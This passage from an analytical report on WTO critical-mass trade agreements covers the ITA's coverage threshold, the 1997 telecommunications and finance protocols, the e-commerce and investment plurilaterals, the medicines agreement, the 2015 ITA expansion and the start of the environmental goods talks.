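| 31 January 1997 | The 29, with New Zealand and Costa Rica agreeing to join | below 90% |
| 3 March 1997 | Singapore group and ten newcomers | a little over 92% |
| 26 March 1997 | 40 | 92.5% |

The eleven governments that joined after Singapore were Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Estonia, India, Israel, Macau, Malaysia, New Zealand, Romania, Slovakia and Thailand. Together they added about nine percentage points. If Malaysia added nearly 5.5 of these, the other ten together added between three and four.

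Without Malaysia the total would have been about 87 per cent, and the participants would have had to rely on the "somewhat short" provision. This gave Malaysia some leverage, but it gained little. The Quad did not add Malaysia's consumer products to the list. Seven participants, including Malaysia, received extra time on a few products, until 2005 at the latest. The other participants rejected a request from Malaysia, India and Thailand to delay some cuts even further.

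The participants did not strictly enforce their own deadlines. Judging by the newsletter's list, only 18 tariff documents had arrived by 1 March. Australia, Israel, New Zealand, Taiwan and Turkey were still preparing theirs, and the list omits the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Under a strict reading of the Annex, these seven would not have been participants, but the group approved all their documents and counted their trade.

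Panama and Poland submitted theirs too late for review. The WTO's *Agreement on the Implementation of the Ministerial Declaration on Trade* (1997) records that the participants arranged to meet again in the week of 14 April to consider them and, once they were approved, to treat them as if they had been submitted on time. By May the agreement covered 43 governments.

The consensus review nearly caused more trouble than the threshold did. The United States had brought a WTO complaint accusing the EU of moving computer-network equipment into a customs category with higher duties. It entered a reservation against the EU's tariff document over the same products, then withdrew it to avoid delaying the agreement. The EU and the United States also had to settle how fast European semiconductor duties would fall. The United States agreed to speed up some of its own cuts and to abolish duties on spirits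 such as vodka and gin.

### How firm was the 92.5 per cent?

The Annex did not specify a reference year or whether "trade" meant exports, imports or both. The latest country figures in the WTO's March newsletter were for 1995, so the Secretariat probably used that year. Raghavan's figure for Malaysia covered imports and exports together.

The product list was a bigger obstacle to precision. International trade statistics follow the six-digit product codes shared by customs authorities around the world, but the ITA often covered only part of a code. Of the 45 codes for machines used to make semiconductors, it covered seven in full and 38 in part. Another 13 items had no agreed code because governments could not settle where to classify products such as computers that also played video. The WTO valued world trade in the covered products at over 500 billion dollars in one newsletter and at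 about 600 billion in the next. With data this imprecise, the half percentage point in 92.5 means little.

The newsletter's 1995 figures are good enough to show who could have blocked the agreement. They cover office machines and telecommunications equipment, a category close but not identical to the ITA's list, and exclude trade within the EU.

| 1995, billion dollars | Exports | Imports | Total |
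|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 98.0 | 139.9 | 237.9 |
| European Union | 57.1 | 104.8 | 161.9 |
| Japan | 106.6 | 37.7 | 144.3 |
| Singapore | 41.3 | 24.7 | 66.0 |
| Malaysia | 32.8 | 22.2 | 55.1 |

If world trade was 600 billion dollars, the higher of the WTO's two figures, exports and imports together came to 1,200 billion. Japan's share of that total was 12 per cent, the EU's was over 13 and the United States' was almost 20, all above the 10 per cent threshold for blocking. A smaller world total would only raise these shares. Singapore could not have blocked on any plausible total, because its share was under 8 per cent even of the 844 billion dollars traded by the ten largest exporters and ten largest importers.

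The three parties that could each have blocked the agreement had drafted it and signed it at Singapore. After that, no single country could stop it by staying out. The agreement still needed another seven percentage points of coverage, and each remaining country could add less than seven.

### From a declaration to binding tariffs

The decision of 26 March did not itself change any government's legal obligations, so each participant that belonged to the WTO had to submit its cuts as a change to its schedule, under a procedure GATT members had adopted in 1980. If no other member objected within the usual three months, the director-general certified the change. Japan had sent in its changes on 7 January, eleven weeks before it could know whether the agreement would go ahead. Six more participants, including the EU and India, followed on 2 April. Others had to complete domestic procedures first,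 and the WTO was still certifying changes during 1998, after the first cuts were due.

Taiwan and Estonia did not yet belong to the WTO. The Annex required governments in this position to make the cuts on their own authority and to include them in their schedules when they joined.

For products without an agreed customs code, most participants added a note to their schedules promising duty-free treatment "wherever the product is classified". The note was meant to prevent a customs office from reimposing a tariff by reclassifying a product.

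A schedule is part of the GATT, so any WTO member, including one that never joined the ITA, can bring a complaint if a government charges a higher duty than its schedule allows. The commitment also stands regardless of later changes in the agreement's coverage, so the threshold protected the participants only once, on 26 March 1997.

### India's technology tariffs

Three disputes over Indian tariffs on mobile phones and related equipment tested the legal status of the ITA. The EU brought its case in April 2019, and Japan and Taiwan brought their own. The same three panellists heard all the cases and reported in April 2023.

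India joined the ITA in March 1997, and the WTO certified the changes to its schedule that October. Governments revise the shared customs codes every few years, and WTO members must then transfer their commitments to the new version. The WTO Secretariat transferred India's commitments to the 2007 codes. India received the drafts in 2013, and the WTO certified the result in August 2015. The updated schedule listed mobile phones, base stations and several other items with zero tariffs.

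In September 2018 India asked to correct the schedule, saying that 15 items were in it by mistake. Canada, China, the EU, Japan, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United States objected, so the correction never took effect. Meanwhile, India was charging duties on some of these products.

In the case Taiwan brought, India told the WTO panel that the ITA was the real source of its commitments. It had agreed in 1997 to free trade in a fixed list of products, and it argued that the list could not grow to include later technology just because the customs codes had changed. India also argued that if the new schedule went further than the ITA, the schedule was invalid because of error. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can sometimes escape an obligation it accepted on a mistaken assumption, if the assumption was an essential basis of its consent and nothing had put the state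 on notice of the mistake.

The panel rejected both arguments. The ITA is not among the agreements that WTO panels can enforce, and the GATT does not mention it. Participants are meant to put their ITA commitments into their schedules, and only the schedules create obligations under WTO law. The panel wrote that the ITA "may have induced India, as a factual matter" to make its commitments, but this did not make the ITA their source. Almost all the third parties that commented on this point took a similar view, including Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States, though Ukraine disagreed.

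On the claim of error, the panel accepted that India had assumed the new schedule would go no further than the ITA, but found that India had not shown that its consent depended on this. The Secretariat had also flagged the items where the scope might have changed. The panel found that India's duties on phones, base stations and other network equipment broke its obligations. India had already removed a separate duty on line telephone handsets in February 2022.

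The rulings had little practical effect. According to Mondaq's *WTO Dispute Over India's Information and Communications Technology Tariffs*, India appealed the report in the EU's case in December 2023. The WTO's Appellate Body was no longer functioning, so the appeal left the dispute unresolved. India had also appealed in Japan's case, and the Indian newspaper Telangana Today reported that Japan urged it to withdraw that appeal. In November 2024 the EU began a consultation on how much the tariffs were costing.

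If the panel was right that the ITA does not create obligations a panel can enforce, a government that thought the participants had miscounted under the 90 per cent clause in March 1997 would presumably have had no case to bring. Its protection was political, since it could refuse to approve the others' documents or hold back the changes to its own schedule.

### Membership and trade since 1997

The agreement has continued to attract members. It had 74 by March 2012, and the WTO's *Information Technology Agreement*, a page archived in December 2020, lists 82, which account for about 97 per cent of world trade in the products covered. China, which the Quad had wanted from the start, took on the commitments when it joined the WTO, as did several other countries, including Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and Vietnam. A country negotiating its entry to the WTO is in a weak position to free ride, since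 existing members can make joining the ITA a condition of entry.

The latest members have added very little coverage. The WTO already gave the figure as 97 per cent in 2012, when the agreement had eight fewer members. (The foreword to the same book says 96.)

The agreement's effect on trade is much harder to establish. According to the WTO's history, world exports of the products it covers almost tripled between 1996 and 2010, to an estimated 1.4 trillion dollars. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the tariff cuts from that of other changes in computers and telephones over those years.

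Tripling in fourteen years means growth of about 8 per cent a year. According to the newsletter of March 1997, trade in office machines and telecommunications equipment grew by 15 per cent a year between 1990 and 1995, before the agreement. At that rate it would have grown sevenfold over the same length of time, by 2010. The products' share of world goods trade did not rise either. The WTO put it at about 10.2 per cent in 1997 and at 9.5 per cent for 2010, although it may not have measured the two in the same way.

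None of this shows that the agreement failed, because such fast growth was unlikely to last and falling prices for chips and computers hold down the value of trade even when quantities rise sharply. But it means that the tripling is not evidence of success.

Removing the tariffs probably had only a modest direct effect on trade, because they were low. In 2012 the medium-sized economies still outside the agreement charged an average tariff of 7 per cent on these products, which the WTO described as comparable to what participants had charged before they joined. Removing a 7 per cent tariff lowers the price to the buyer by at most 6.5 per cent. For this price cut alone to triple trade, each 1 per cent fall in price would have to raise sales by around 16 per cent, which is not believable.

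The effect may have been larger than this calculation suggests, for two reasons. First, electronics makers often ship components across several borders before they finish a product, and may pay a tariff at each one. Second, the same outsiders' schedules allowed them to charge 33 per cent on average, nearly five times what they actually charged. A participant gives up that freedom, which matters to a firm deciding where to build a factory that will run for decades. How much either factor added is an open question. A convincing estimate would have to compare participants with similar countries that stayed out, or covered products with similar ones that the list omitted, before and after each country joined.

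### Was the sector a special case?

Ruggiero said that the ITA and an agreement on telecommunications services reached the month before amounted to a new trade round. But Raghavan (1997) reported in *IT Accord Tariff Cuts to Begin 1 July* that critics in Geneva thought the ITA might mean that governments would free trade only in sectors where rich countries were dominant. The ITA left out consumer electronics, which many developing countries assembled for export. Nothing similar was on offer for agriculture, or for clothing and textiles, where quotas against developing countries still had eight years to run.

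The critics were right that the sector had unusual advantages. Trade was so concentrated that fourteen signatures brought the agreement within seven percentage points of the threshold. The Quad's tariffs on most of the products were already low. The industry lobbied for the agreement on both sides of the Atlantic and in Japan, whereas in most sectors some producers would have lobbied against it. American negotiators also had authority left over from the Uruguay Round that happened to cover electronics.

 

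The agreement's most important advantage was probably that businesses use the products it covers, such as computers and chips, to produce other things. A government that taxes these products therefore raises costs for its own firms. In Malaysia, a tariff on imported chips raised the cost of the country's own exports. Such a country gains little by staying outside the agreement to keep its tariffs. A country with a large home market and an electronics industry that sells mainly to it has more reason to keep them. Brazil and the other leading Latin American economies stayed out in 1997. Their exporters still received duty-free access, but their governments gave up a say in later decisions about which products to cover.

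The sector alone cannot explain the agreement, because governments had failed to agree on much the same products only a few years earlier. During the Uruguay Round, proposals failed in about fifteen sectors, including electronics, and succeeded in twelve others. Between that failure and 1996, the industry organised itself and the EU gained a place in the semiconductor arrangement.

The product-list review that the Quad had promised for October 1997 supports the same conclusion. It involved the same industry and largely the same governments, many of which already had tariffs at or near zero on related goods. But they could not agree on an expansion, and participants did not conclude one until 2015.

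## Services agreements: telecommunications and finance in 1997, domestic regulation in 2021

In February 1997, 69 governments agreed to open their telephone markets to foreign competition. In December of that year, a similar group reached an agreement on banking and insurance. Trade scholars usually class both deals, like the Information Technology Agreement, as critical-mass agreements, but neither text sets a percentage threshold. The governments with the largest markets decided when enough others had made adequate offers, and in both sectors the United States initially decided that too few had.

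Both agreements fall under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), the WTO's counterpart to the GATT for services. The MFN rule applies here too, so a member that opens a service in its schedule must open it to firms from every member. But when governments extended the telecommunications and finance talks beyond the Uruguay Round, they kept the right to list MFN exemptions when the talks ended. A government that disliked the other offers could therefore open its market only to countries that opened theirs, a protection against free riding that tariff negotiators lacked.

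### The American refusal of April 1996

The telecommunications talks were due to end in April 1996. By then 48 governments had made 34 offers, according to ITC-ILO's *The WTO Negotiations on Basic Telecommunications*. (The EU made one offer for its fifteen members.) The United States would not close the deal on these terms because it thought too many important markets had offered little or nothing. It was particularly worried about satellites and international calls. American firms were planning worldwide satellite phone networks, which would need permission to operate in each country.

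When a phone company delivered a call from abroad, it charged the caller's company a fee, which a state monopoly could set far above its costs. Under MFN, the United States would have had to let such a monopoly open an American subsidiary and deliver its own calls there cheaply, while American companies kept paying the high fee for calls in the other direction.

The participants kept their offers and gave themselves more time. A statement issued in Hong Kong, *WTO reaches agreement on basic telecommunications*, called the outcome an agreement that would take effect on 1 January 1998. Participants could still adjust their commitments between 15 January and 15 February 1997.

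The EU, the United States and Slovakia submitted the first revised offers in November 1996. By the February 1997 deadline, 55 schedules covered 69 governments, 21 more than in April 1996. The Irish Times' *Telecom pact hailed as major economic boost for world trade* reported that the American government held out until the last few hours, pressing Canada and Japan to allow more foreign ownership of their phone companies. It then signed, with an MFN exemption limited to certain satellite broadcasting services. Later that year, its regulator capped the fees that American companies could pay abroad for international calls, which made it less harmful to leave some monopolies outside the deal.

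The participants' markets accounted for more than 91 per cent of the world's telecommunications revenue in 1995. This figure is a poor measure of what had changed since April 1996. The participants' share was probably already high when the United States refused a deal, because the United States, the EU and Japan had made offers by then and earned most of the world's revenue. The United States wanted better offers as well as more of them, and a share of revenue does not measure how far a government opens its market.

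SUNS's *Trade* (1998), a report on the agreement's entry into force, makes the same point about a later WTO figure, which gave the 72 participants at that time nearly 93 per cent of annual telecommunications revenue of 600 billion dollars. The report warns against treating the 600 billion as the value of the market being opened. The 93 per cent included all the participants' revenue, even from services they kept closed. Only 56 governments had made commitments on international calls, and about 25 of the 61 that made offers on voice telephone services would phase them in.

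### The Fourth Protocol: acceptance by everyone

New services schedules take legal effect through a protocol, a short treaty to which governments attach them. Governments attached the telecommunications schedules to the Fourth Protocol to the GATS. Under the text in Tractatenblad (1997), the Dutch treaty gazette, it would take effect at the start of 1998 if every member with a schedule attached ("all Members concerned") had accepted it.

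This condition is stricter than any percentage threshold below 100. Dominica, a Caribbean island with about 70,000 people, could block entry into force by this route as easily as the United States could. But the same paragraph included a fallback: if some acceptances were missing on 1 December 1997, the members that had accepted by that date could decide, before 1 January 1998, to put the protocol into force. Like the fallback clauses in the cocoa and timber agreements, this one set no minimum number or share for the decision.

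The governments needed the fallback because, going by the dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Fourth Protocol to the General Agreement on Trade in Services*, 49 of the 69 had accepted by 1 December. The other 20 included Argentina, Belgium, Brazil and Spain. The members that had accepted then missed the second deadline, 1 January, for agreeing on a date for entry into force. According to the WTO's record of its legal instruments, the Council for Trade in Services, where every WTO member has a seat, had to restore their power to decide.

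On 26 January 1998, the governments that had accepted the telecommunications protocol decided to bring it into force, although thirteen others still had not accepted. The United States had at first resisted going ahead without all of them, but at this meeting it agreed that the protocol should enter into force as soon as possible, and Japan proposed 5 February. The five-week delay probably made little difference, since the largest markets were already opening. According to the Congressional Research Service (2001), the American regulator had adopted an open-entry standard for firms from WTO countries in November 1997, and EU markets opened on 1 January 1998.

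The other thirteen governments had until 31 July 1998 to accept. Romania accepted two days after the January meeting, and six more, including Belgium and Argentina, did so between late May and the deadline. Ghana followed in December 1998, Dominica in 2000, Papua New Guinea in 2002 and the Philippines in 2006. The Dutch database shows that Brazil signed in June 1997 but never accepted. If the agreement could have entered into force only by unanimous acceptance, Brazil alone would have prevented it.

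### Finance: an interim deal without the United States

The financial services talks had reached a similar point in mid-1995. The United States judged that other countries' offers, especially those of fast-growing Asian and Latin American economies, were too weak to justify guaranteeing all WTO members access to its market. It listed a broad MFN exemption, which let it treat new foreign banks and insurers according to how their home countries treated American ones.

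The EU persuaded most of the other participants to keep their improved offers despite the American absence. Under the interim deal of July 1995, these commitments would apply until the end of 1997, and governments could improve, change or withdraw them in the last two months of that year. The temporary deal gave participants some of the protection of a threshold, because they could reconsider before making their commitments permanent.

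Governments reached the permanent financial services agreement on 12 December 1997. Seventy of them submitted improved schedules, which the WTO said brought more than 95 per cent of world trade in banking, insurance, securities and financial information under the agreement. The United States withdrew its broad exemption in return for better offers. With Malaysia in mind, it kept a narrow exemption for insurance, aimed at countries that forced American owners to sell part of their existing businesses.

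The Fifth Protocol, which carried these schedules, had the same two-step entry condition as the Fourth. It nearly failed because governments were slow to accept it formally. Raghavan (1999), in *Trade*, counted only 23 acceptances on 19 January 1999, ten days before the deadline, and 54 out of 71 by the deadline. The Irish Times' *Date for opening up of financial markets agreed* gives a slightly lower count of 52 governments, with more than 90 per cent of the world market, which chose 1 March 1999 as the date of entry into force and gave the rest until 15 June to accept.

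| | Fourth Protocol (telecommunications) | Fifth Protocol (finance) |
|---|---|---|
| Main entry condition | Acceptance by all members with schedules attached | The same |
| Fallback | Those that had accepted by 1 December 1997 could decide before 1 January 1998 | Those that had accepted before 30 January 1999 could decide within 30 days |
| Acceptances when the main condition failed | 49 of 69 | 54 of 71 |
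| Entry into force | 5 February 1998 | 1 March 1999 |
| Percentage in the clause | None | None |

The Fifth Protocol set the period for deciding after the acceptance deadline and did not tie it to a fixed starting date for the agreement, so governments did not need the Services Council's help. Some participants again accepted very late. Australia did so in May 1999, Bolivia in 2002, and Brazil, which had signed in June 1998, in March 2016, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Fifth Protocol to the General Agreement on Trade in Services*.

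### In what sense these agreements needed a critical mass

The two protocols depended on critical mass at two moments. Before the negotiations closed, each government could hold back its offer, or claim an MFN exemption, until it was satisfied with what the others had offered. After the acceptance deadline, the governments that had accepted could go ahead only if they were willing to do so without the rest. The figures of 91, 93 and 95 per cent described the result, and no government's obligations depended on them.

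Because the telecommunications negotiators did not set a critical-mass percentage, they did not have to decide whether to count revenue or traffic, or how to value a promise to open a market in 2003. A percentage would have been a poor guide in April 1996, when the largest participants were all at the table and the dispute was over the quality of the offers. But without one, nobody could know in advance what would satisfy the United States, which was still asking Canada and Japan for more on the last day.

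A written threshold would have left the American veto in place. The participants accounted for 91 per cent of the world telecommunications market, so under a 90 per cent clause, any country with much more than one per cent of the market could have stopped the agreement by staying out. The United States had the largest share. The threshold would have removed the formal veto of small participants such as Dominica, but the fallback clause did that anyway.

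### Domestic regulation through schedules

In December 2021, 67 WTO members with more than 90 per cent of world services trade finished the next large services agreement, a set of rules on how governments license and authorise service suppliers. Foreign architects, insurers or courier firms may have a right to enter a market and still wait years for a licence. Participants must, for example, publish their requirements, handle applications within a reasonable time, charge reasonable fees and avoid discriminating between men and women. The rules apply in sectors that a participant has already opened in its schedule.

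Each participant wrote the Services Domestic Regulation disciplines into its own services schedule rather than asking the rest of the WTO to adopt them. Telecommunications negotiators had done the same in 1997 with a common paper on fair regulation of phone companies. The GATS allows a member to add commitments on "qualifications, standards or licensing matters", and the new rules closely fit that description. The agreement is open in that firms from all WTO members benefit. The 2021 declaration set no coverage threshold for entry into force, and a participant's promise did not lapse if others were slow to act.

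There was also less reason to set a threshold for domestic regulation. A government that speeds up its licensing procedures also helps its own firms, and running a separate, slower procedure for outsiders would be inconvenient. Outsiders benefit without making commitments in return, but this places little burden on the participants.

India and South Africa opposed the method more than the content. In a February 2021 paper on plurilateral talks in general, they argued that a group of members could not create new WTO rules through schedules, because that would bypass the amendment procedure, which requires consensus. On domestic regulation, they could also point out that the GATS gives the task of writing such rules to the Services Council, where all members are represented. The participants replied that they were only adding to their own obligations, as the GATS lets any member do. The participants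 had the stronger argument on the text, but the objectors reasonably feared that rules written by a group would in practice end the wider negotiation.

Other members have 45 days to object to an improvement in a services schedule, a shorter period than for tariffs. India and South Africa used this procedure to delay the changes that participants submitted in late 2022. Both governments lifted their objections after consultations with the participants, and ministers announced at the Abu Dhabi conference in February 2024 that the disciplines had begun to take effect. By then 72 members had joined, accounting for about 92 per cent of world services trade.

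### Electronic commerce: blocked at Annex 4

At the same Abu Dhabi conference, India, South Africa and Türkiye blocked a request to add the Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement to Annex 4 of the WTO's founding treaty. Adding an agreement to Annex 4 requires every member's consent, and a member can refuse without showing that the agreement harms its rights. It can also refuse again at the next meeting, whereas an objection to a schedule leads to consultations about a specific change.

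The groups behind the investment and e-commerce agreements chose the harder route because much of what the agreements cover, such as investment in factories or data protection, does not fit easily into schedules of commitments on goods and services. Under Article 3, the Agreement on Electronic Commerce also creates no rights for members that have not accepted it.

The e-commerce group asked to add its agreement to Annex 4 in February and December 2025 but failed to get consensus. At the March 2026 ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, it therefore decided to start the agreement outside Annex 4. DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026), a joint statement by Australia, Japan and Singapore, puts the group at 66 members with about 70 per cent of world trade. The agreement requires governments to recognise electronic contracts and signatures,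 protect online consumers and act against spam. It also bans customs duties on electronic transmissions between the parties. That ban became more valuable two days after the group's decision, when a WTO-wide moratorium on such duties expired for the first time since 1998, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026).

The 70 per cent figure is again only descriptive. Under Article 29 in the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026), the agreement enters into force thirty days after the 45th acceptance, whatever the accepting members' share of trade. Under a footnote, an acceptance by the EU counts as 27, one for each member state.

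This makes the EU a blocking party. The declaration lists 40 participants, counting the EU as one, so without it the others can supply at most 39 acceptances. With it, they need only 18 of those 39. China and Japan have one acceptance each and cannot block, although either trades more than the eighteen smallest participants combined. New members would weaken the EU's veto, and Chile said in June that it would soon join, but six would have to do so before the others could reach 45 alone. (Some sources give the total as 67, probably because they count the EU itself as well as its 27 members.)

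The United States helped launch the e-commerce negotiations but is not a participant. Its refusal was enough to stop the telecommunications deal in April 1996, whereas the e-commerce group went ahead without it. Free riding probably explains much of the difference. Under MFN, American phone companies would have gained access to every participant's market whether or not the United States opened its own, but only parties to the e-commerce agreement have legal rights under it.

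The interim arrangements are meant to reproduce what a place in the WTO would have provided. The parties will settle disputes under a copy of the WTO's procedures, with arbitrators hearing appeals, and the arrangements end if the agreement enters Annex 4. The participants also want the WTO's director-general to hold the acceptances and its secretariat to service the agreement. India and Pakistan challenged this in July 2026, joined by the United States and Brazil, which normally support plurilateral work, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). India asked what institutional basis the arrangements had without consensus. The director-general replied that acting as depositary complied with international law and that no WTO rule prevented it.

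The argument resumed in October, when the United States said the director-general had no authority to act as depositary while the Annex 4 request was blocked, and the EU disagreed (Trade β Blog, *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’*, 2026). Governments could probably name another depositary, so the dispute threatens the agreement's standing in the WTO more than its entry into force.

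The WTO's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027* reports that the coordinators called mid-2027 an "ambitious but feasible target" for the 45 acceptances. Domestic procedures can take a long time even in a willing country. Switzerland's government, for example, opened a public consultation in October 2026 that runs until 28 January 2027, according to Ziegler (2026), in *WTO*.

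### Investment facilitation: one objector left

The investment agreement has more supporters but has achieved less. It asks governments to publish their investment rules and simplify their approval procedures, and does not cover market access or disputes between investors and states. According to a presentation by IISD (2026), there had been twelve requests to add the agreement to Annex 4 by February 2025, when India and Türkiye were still objecting. The presentation also records the argument that members had agreed in 2004 to drop investment from the WTO's negotiations. Türkiye withdrew its objection at Yaoundé, leaving only India opposed.

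India told the conference that members should first agree on guardrails and legal safeguards for plurilaterals in general, according to India Shipping News' *The 14th Ministerial Conference of the WTO concluded on March 30, 2026* (2026). In September, India circulated a proposal for such guardrails. Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) asked whether this meant India's resistance was softening, and answered "Maybe yes. Maybe no."

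Unlike the e-commerce group, the investment group left Yaoundé without interim arrangements. Its 129 participants said only that they would explore "practical pathways" to implementation, according to the EU-Africa Chamber's *Members participating in Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement issue joint ministerial declaration*. Two more members had joined by June. The American proposal to admit a plurilateral to the WTO once its participants reach "x" per cent of trade might help such a group, depending on x. It would help the e-commerce group, which accounts for about 70 per cent of world trade, only if members set x well below the 90 per cent of the ITA. In December 2026 India was still resisting both agreements, and *India's WTO Paradox* (Mehta, 2026) argued that this clashed with its domestic reforms.

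## Tariff agreements on medicines, newer technology products and environmental goods

Governments have pursued three other open tariff deals on the same principle as the Information Technology Agreement (ITA). The 1994 agreement on medicines is still in operation, but its participants' share of trade in medicines has fallen. The 2015 expansion of the ITA nearly failed because the other participants needed China's participation. Talks on environmental goods collapsed in December 2016, even though the participants accounted for about 90 per cent of trade in those goods.

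### Medicines: a share that fell after entry

The medicines agreement came out of the Uruguay Round and took effect on 1 January 1995. According to *Pharmaceutical Products and Chemical Intermediates, Fourth Review* (Stone 2010), a report for the US International Trade Commission, 22 countries abolished tariffs on about 7,000 medicines and the chemicals used to make them, whichever WTO member they came from.

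USTR says that the countries joining accounted for about 90 per cent of world production of these chemicals "at that time". In 2012 an earlier version of the same page, *Pharmaceuticals*, still gave the figure in the present tense. The 90 per cent seems to have been a description of the group, as in the services agreements of 1997, rather than a condition for entry into force.

The most recent figure for the participants' share of world trade in medicines is lower, at 78 per cent in 2018, down from 90 per cent in 1995 (Bauer and Lamprecht, 2021, *How Tariffs Impact Access to Medicines*). The size of the fall is uncertain because both numbers come from a trade magazine and measure trade, whereas USTR's measures production.

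Countries outside the agreement have almost certainly increased their share of world trade in medicines. Bauer's *The Compounding Effect of Tariffs on Medicines* covers nine large emerging economies outside it, including Brazil, China, India and Russia. Their trade in medicines grew by 98 per cent between 2007 and 2016, while world trade in medicines grew by 33 per cent. They had about 17 per cent of the world total in 2016, which implies between 11 and 12 per cent in 2007.

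Membership did grow, from 22 countries to 34, but almost entirely because the European Union took in new members. None of the nine joined.

| Per cent | India | China | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tariff on medicines | 9.4 | 4.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest tariff its schedule allows on medicines | 40 | 6 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Average tariff on active ingredients | 7.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
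| Highest tariff its schedule allows on active ingredients | 70 | 9 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

These figures, from Bauer and Lamprecht, show the position around 2020. India and China were both free riding, but they affected the participants differently. India exported 10.7 billion dollars more in finished medicines than it imported in 2016, so its manufacturers competed duty-free in Europe and America while a tariff of nearly 10 per cent protected them at home. China imported 11.3 billion dollars more than it exported, so it mattered to the participants' drug companies more as an export market that still had a tariff than as a competitor.

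India could also legally raise its tariff on some medicines to 40 per cent, whereas China had almost no room to raise its own. Joining would therefore have restricted India's tariff policy more than China's.

The agreement's product coverage has also shrunk. A new medicine packaged for sale is normally duty-free at once. But most active ingredients imported in bulk qualify only if the participants have put them on a list, as Stone explains. By 2021 the participants had updated the list four times, most recently adding 735 items from January 2011. An ingredient developed since then could face a tariff of up to 6.5 per cent in the United States. Bauer and Lamprecht estimate that the EU and the United States each collected nearly 1.2 billion dollars in tariffs on active ingredients in 2018, partly because the list was out of date.

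### Did the participants have a remedy?

Participants in the pharmaceutical agreement had no practical remedy if its coverage of world trade fell. The periodic reviews deal with which products are included, not which governments take part. As in the ITA, the tariff cuts remain binding even if coverage falls. A government that wanted to restore its tariffs would have to renegotiate its schedule and offer compensation to the members affected. Under the MFN rule, the new tariff would also apply to the other participants, which had kept their commitments.

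Bauer and Lamprecht modelled a similar case, in which EU and American tariffs on medicines and ingredients rose to 25 per cent. They estimated that India's exports of medicines would fall by 35 per cent and China's by 81 per cent. So the participants could have done a lot of damage to the outsiders. But such a threat is hard to make credible, because both countries are important suppliers of cheap generic drugs and the tariffs would also have harmed patients in the participating countries.

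Persuasion was the only remaining way to bring in new members. The OECD has suggested that involving emerging economies in arrangements like this one will become more important as their industries grow, but persuasion has had little effect so far. Brazil, China, India, Russia and South Africa were all still outside when Stevens and Banik called for new members in *End tariffs on medicine to improve access* during the Covid-19 pandemic.

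The participants have nevertheless kept the agreement for three decades. This fits Low's argument that free riding matters only when it makes participants want to leave. At 78 per cent they still had most of one another's concessions, and their health systems and drug makers benefited from cheaper imports wherever the imports came from.

### The ITA expansion: too large to leave out

In May 2012 several governments proposed adding newer products to the ITA, according to EU Monitor, a site that tracks EU legislation. By then China traded far more ITA products than it had in 1996. WTO figures show its exports of these products rising from 11 billion dollars in 1996 to 549 billion in 2013, and its imports from 13 billion to 412 billion.

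World exports of these products were about 1.4 trillion dollars in 2010. Even if they had doubled by 2013, which they surely had not, China would have accounted for 17 per cent of exports and imports combined, enough to block an agreement with a 90 per cent threshold. This is only a rough guide, because the expansion covered different products. Going ahead without China, the world's largest exporter of electronics, would also have given it duty-free access to everyone else's market in return for nothing.

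China used this position to keep products off the list. *Critical Mass Agreements* (Winslett 2017) cites press coverage of the dispute. Chinese demands for exclusions held up the talks in July 2013. The talks broke down again in November, when China would not shorten its list of exclusions enough to satisfy the other participants. The Chinese press blamed the United States for walking out.

The two countries reached an understanding on 11 November 2014, but a month later the Financial Times reported that the wider deal was "teetering" as China again refused to compromise. China stopped blocking the deal only in July 2015, and governments agreed the text on 24 July.

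The declaration, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2016), set a coverage threshold close to that of 1996. Each party had to begin its tariff cuts once the parties had approved, by consensus, draft schedules representing "approximately 90 per cent of world trade" in the products. As in 1996, the WTO Secretariat would calculate the share from the most recent data. Unlike the 1996 text, the declaration made no allowance for coverage "somewhat short" of 90 per cent and fixed no date for a decision. It set target dates for submitting and reviewing the schedules, but had no provision for what would happen if the approved schedules fell short of the threshold.

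The participants' final share was about 90 per cent, according to EU Monitor, which left almost no margin above the threshold. China, the EU and the United States could each have blocked the agreement whoever else joined. Once the group had formed, losing a medium-sized exporter such as Malaysia might also have taken it below the threshold, depending on how loosely the others interpreted "approximately".

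Ministers announced in Nairobi on 16 December 2015 that the talks had concluded. The WTO's *Ministerial Statement on the Expansion of Trade in Information Technology Products* (2015) lists 24 participants, counting the EU as one. India, which had joined the ITA in 1997, was not among them. The statement values annual world exports of the 201 products at about 1.3 trillion dollars, roughly a tenth of world trade, excluding trade within the EU and Hong Kong's re-exports.

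The products include new kinds of integrated circuit, satellite navigation equipment and medical scanners. They also include microphones, television cameras and radar, which the largest traders had refused to add in 1997. Some traces of hard bargaining remain in the wording, such as an item that covers parts for televisions and monitors but excludes organic light-emitting diode panels for television sets.

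China also got more time to cut its tariffs. The standard timetable was four annual cuts ending in July 2019, with longer periods "in limited circumstances". CSIS's *Environmental Goods Agreement*, a 2021 study mainly about the later environmental talks, reports that China put 40 per cent of the 201 products in the slowest group, which had seven years to complete the cuts. The other governments had to accept a narrower list and a slower timetable from China in return for its participation.

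### Environmental goods: a critical mass without a number

By the time the ITA expansion was complete, many of the same governments were negotiating tariffs on goods such as wind turbine parts, air filters and water treatment equipment. They started from a list of 54 products on which members of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) had promised in 2012 to cut tariffs to 5 per cent or less.

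Fourteen participants announced plans for an Environmental Goods Agreement at Davos in January 2014. According to USTR's *Joint Statement Regarding Trade in Environmental Goods* (2014), the agreement would "take effect once a critical mass of WTO Members participates". In July, USTR's *Joint Statement Regarding the Launch of the Environmental Goods Agreement Negotiations* (2014) promised MFN treatment "once a critical mass of Members agree to participate". Neither statement gave a percentage or specified what to measure. The talks could therefore begin without an argument about the number, though one came later.

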